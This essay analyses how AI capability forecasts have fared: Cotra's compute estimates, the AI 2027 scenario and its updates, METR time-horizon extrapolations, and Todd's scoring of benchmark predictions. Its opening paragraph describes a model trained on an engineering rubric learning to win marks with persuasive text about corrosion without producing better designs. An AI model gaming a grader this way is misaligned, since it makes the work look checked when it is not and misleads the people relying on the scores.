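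A rubric might award marks to a design for considering corrosion, giving reasons for its choice of pump and leaving room for inspection. When careful engineers write the designs, these features probably do go with better plants. But a model trained on the rubric could raise its marks by learning to write a convincing paragraph on corrosion, without choosing a better alloy. Developers can slow this down by changing the criteria, keeping some of them out of training, and sending a sample of high-scoring designs to engineers for physical tests. If marks keep rising but test results don't, further training on that rubric is no longer useful. These checks would still miss faults that take years to appear.

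### Testing a model on outcomes it has never seen

A fair test would be to train a model on early signals and judge it on final results. Training a model only on old text makes this possible without waiting, because the later results are already known. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained only on text from before 1931. The model predicts that a second world war is unlikely. According to *Introducing talkie*, its makers plan to measure how forecasts get worse over longer periods and whether larger models do better. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists similar models, including ChronoGPT, a series with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

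For engineering projects, researchers could train models of several sizes on text from before 2012. Half of the models would also practise on early signals from that period, such as 90-day forecasts and first-year milestones. All of them would then read the plans and first-year reports of 800 projects that began soon after 2012, and forecast which would finish on budget and work as intended. Researchers would compare these forecasts with a baseline, the average record for each type of project. With 800 projects, a difference of about five percentage points in the share of correct forecasts would be detectable. If the practice helped larger models forecast seven-year results as much as 90-day ones, early signals could substitute for late results, as the case for scaling requires. They would not be a substitute if the gain faded as the forecasts got longer.

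That test covers forecasts but not decisions, because nobody knows how the old projects would have gone with different choices. To test decisions, owners of 100 new projects could each pick 50, such as which supplier to use for a component, and randomly assign each one to a model trained on early signals or to their own engineers. They would record the early measurements, then check the results after two, four and seven years. The surrogate condition would hold if, among decisions with the same early measurements and starting conditions, the final results didn't depend on whether the model or an engineer had made the choice.

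## What forecasts built on scaling predicted, and how they fared

Nobody can score a forecast of AI progress before its target date, but several forecasts based on scaling are now old enough to score, at least in part.

### Why Cotra's 2020 dates were too late

Cotra estimated in 2020 that a developer could afford to train transformative AI by about 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. A longer effective horizon in her model leads to a later date.

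The table shows roughly how much later. It starts from GPT-3, which took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, and assumes that effective computing power grows at a constant rate. Effective computing power combines the amount of computing with how efficiently algorithms use it. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold a year.

| Horizon | Operations needed | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
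|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| About 1 year | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |

Cotra's own median was later than any of these dates because she expected growth to slow and gave some weight to much larger requirements. The one-year horizon gives a date about 13 years later than the 32-second one at the growth rate she expected, and about seven years later at the actual rate.

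Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra assumed they would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of 68% a year, but she chose a lower figure because researchers can't aim directly at a transformative model the way they can at a simple benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like that benchmark. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

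In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. A 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, which accounted for AI speeding up research, gave 2043. In 2025, John Crox put newer figures from Epoch AI into Davidson's version, and the date moved to 2030.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of horizon hardly affected the median, because the shortest and longest horizons roughly cancelled out. If so, the failure of the 2052 date isn't evidence that models need little training to learn long tasks. It also says METR's results rule out the shortest horizon, but METR measures the tasks a model can do, while Cotra's horizon concerns how much experience the model needs in training. No one can tell which of her horizons was right until somebody trains a transformative model.

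### AI 2027 and the gaps beyond benchmarks

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, dealt with long projects differently. Its timelines forecast first estimated when AI would match strong human experts on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored machine-learning research tasks. It then listed abilities the benchmark leaves out, including handling large, complicated codebases and working without outside feedback. The forecasters estimated how long developers would need to achieve each ability at the current pace of progress, added up the times, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up the research.

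This method treats missing feedback as a delay of some number of months, which is reasonable if skill at checkable tasks keeps transferring to other work. But if the critics are right about data, developers could continue at the current pace indefinitely without crossing the gap, unless they found a new source of feedback. This gap was also fairly mild, since a programmer without ready-made tests can write some.

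The group later based its dates on METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. He had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and had lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. He based this change on how impressive he found one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

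By August the group preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which finite time horizon, if any, would amount to full automation of coding.

The most recent forecasts give even earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means that a company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. By its definition, such AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task, which would include planning a power plant. But its simple extrapolations all start from measures of AI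 research and programming, and none uses results from projects with delayed feedback.

Their main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Mowshowitz notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. Even so, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

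How well the original scenario has done depends on the measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% when more data came in. At 75%, three years of the scenario would take four. By contrast, according to Lifland and colleagues, the speed-up that AI gives to research is now five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario did worst on everyday research. Naam estimates that it overstated the length of the tasks AI can do inside AI companies more than 100-fold. That is nearly seven doublings, or two years of progress at METR's November pace.

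### Forecasters who expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Many came from LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard problems with known answers (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
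| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon on METR's tasks (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving a major open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
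| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | No large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a company leader predicted something within six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18 months.

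The largest error was in mathematics. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did foresee the progress, in a July 2025 prediction that Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy".

Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how fast low benchmark scores rise. On a steady trend, a score that has just doubled from 2% to 4% is likely to go from 10% to 20% in the same time, but he had expected something closer to 12%.

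Cotra, who now works at METR, underestimated progress again in January 2026. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she predicted that the best time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved at least once 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

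METR's November figure of about a working week is near the top of Cotra's January range and well below her revised guess. She may have raised her forecast too much, though METR's measurements are imprecise and it has changed its tasks.

### From a working week to 10,000 hours

A project of 10,000 human hours would take five people about a year. If a model's time horizon is *h* hours, the horizon has to double log₂(10,000/*h*) times to reach 10,000 hours. The table uses two current estimates of *h* and two doubling times, METR's November figure of 3.6 months and its older figure of seven months.

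| Starting point | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success, METR's tasks, November 2026 | 8 | 29 months, spring 2029 | 56 months, summer 2031 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success, OpenAI's research work, October 2026 | 15 | 55 months, spring 2031 | 106 months, summer 2035 |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra have reached a working week, taken here as 40 hours. The 16 minutes are Naam's adjusted estimate.

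These starting points differ 150-fold, but they measure different things. On the curve from the worked example, requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts a time horizon to a quarter. METR's outsiders and OpenAI's own staff may also differ tenfold in speed, which would bring the combined factor to 40. The remaining factor of about four would then be due to real research being messier than METR's tasks.

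The second row also assumes that everyday research work improves as fast as METR's benchmark. Between March and October, the rough 80% time horizon in OpenAI's data grew only 1.3-fold. At that pace, 15 doublings would take about 23 years. Seven months of data can't support a 23-year forecast, but the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on which trend continues.

Extrapolations from faster trends have already failed. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the online post *Over eight months of progress in two* calculated that time horizons would grow from 87 hours to 11,136 hours by the end of 2026 if they doubled every month. That is about 280 times METR's November figure. According to the post, such a short doubling time was unlikely to last.

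In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale, then used models that METR had also tested to convert that scale into time horizons. They extended the trend and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval spans more than three doublings, and it doesn't allow for a change in the trend itself.

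These dates don't include calendar delay, because time horizons count only hours of human work. If a model reached 10,000 hours in spring 2029 and immediately started a seven-year power plant project, the final result would come in 2036. A hundred people working on the plant for those seven years would also put in about 1.4 million hours, which is another seven doublings beyond 10,000.

On the other hand, an agent may not need a 10,000-hour time horizon to complete 10,000 hours of work. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that hardly any task is a year long in the way that debugging one fault is an hour long, and that most big software projects consist of pieces that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some planning and others doing the pieces. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point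 about AI companies, where projects continue even though the average employee may stay for less than a year.

Cotra doubts that splitting projects into smaller tasks will fully work, because people on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that written task descriptions don't capture. Dividing a six-month project well enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. A two-month task is only about three doublings from 40 hours, or 11 months at the November pace. Even partial success at splitting projects would therefore bring the dates forward a lot, though it wouldn't shorten the wait for results.

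### What drives the trend

An extrapolation works only as long as the trend's causes persist. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth to better algorithms, though he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this total includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter replied that the very largest models may have used more.

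Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, compared with about three times in the Astral Codex Ten review. If the computing power used for training also grows 3.6-fold each year, better algorithms account for 46% of the doublings in effective computing power at the lower rate and 58% at the higher one. Cotra's assumptions implied about 20%.

The division isn't clean, because some algorithms help more as training runs get larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A developer that used the method but kept its training runs small would gain little. Growth could slow by more than these shares suggest if spending on computing stopped rising. But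 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress could speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

Reinforcement learning has been another large source of recent gains. Developers can separate its effect from that of pretraining using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. By Naam's rule of five points per doubling, that ten-point rise would correspond to two doublings of the 80% time horizon. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all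 of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from letting models reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Epoch's own index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

This history suggests why growth might slow. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold and spend only 9% more in total. Once it takes half the budget, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Some forecasters therefore expected time horizons to return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown yet. If the slowdown came after four more doublings, the 10,000-hour mark would be 42 months away instead of 29.

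Pretraining may make up for some of this. OpenAI's pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, and Radar Digital cites a METR estimate that the company's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured capabilities haven't accelerated nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artefact.

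For long projects, the source of the growth matters as much as its speed. These projects provide few scored attempts for reinforcement learning to use. Better algorithms could help more, but researchers measure them by how much they reduce the computation a model needs to reach the same score. A method that halves the computation doesn't necessarily halve the number of finished projects a model must learn from.

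### Predictions about whole jobs

Forecasts about entire jobs have erred in the other direction, predicting change too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026. One was correct: that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were premature, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and some may come true later. But they fit the rest of the record, in which AI has exceeded expectations on benchmarks and in mathematics while the wider economy has changed about as slowly as most forecasters expected.

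Sceptics have lost credibility on what models can do with problems that a computer can check. But the results in mathematics don't count against their argument about scarce data, which implies fast progress where computers can supply unlimited scored practice and slow progress elsewhere. Those results fit the case for scaling equally well. Only results from long projects can distinguish between the two arguments, and a forecast made in 2025 about a seven-year AI-led project can't be scored until at least 2032.
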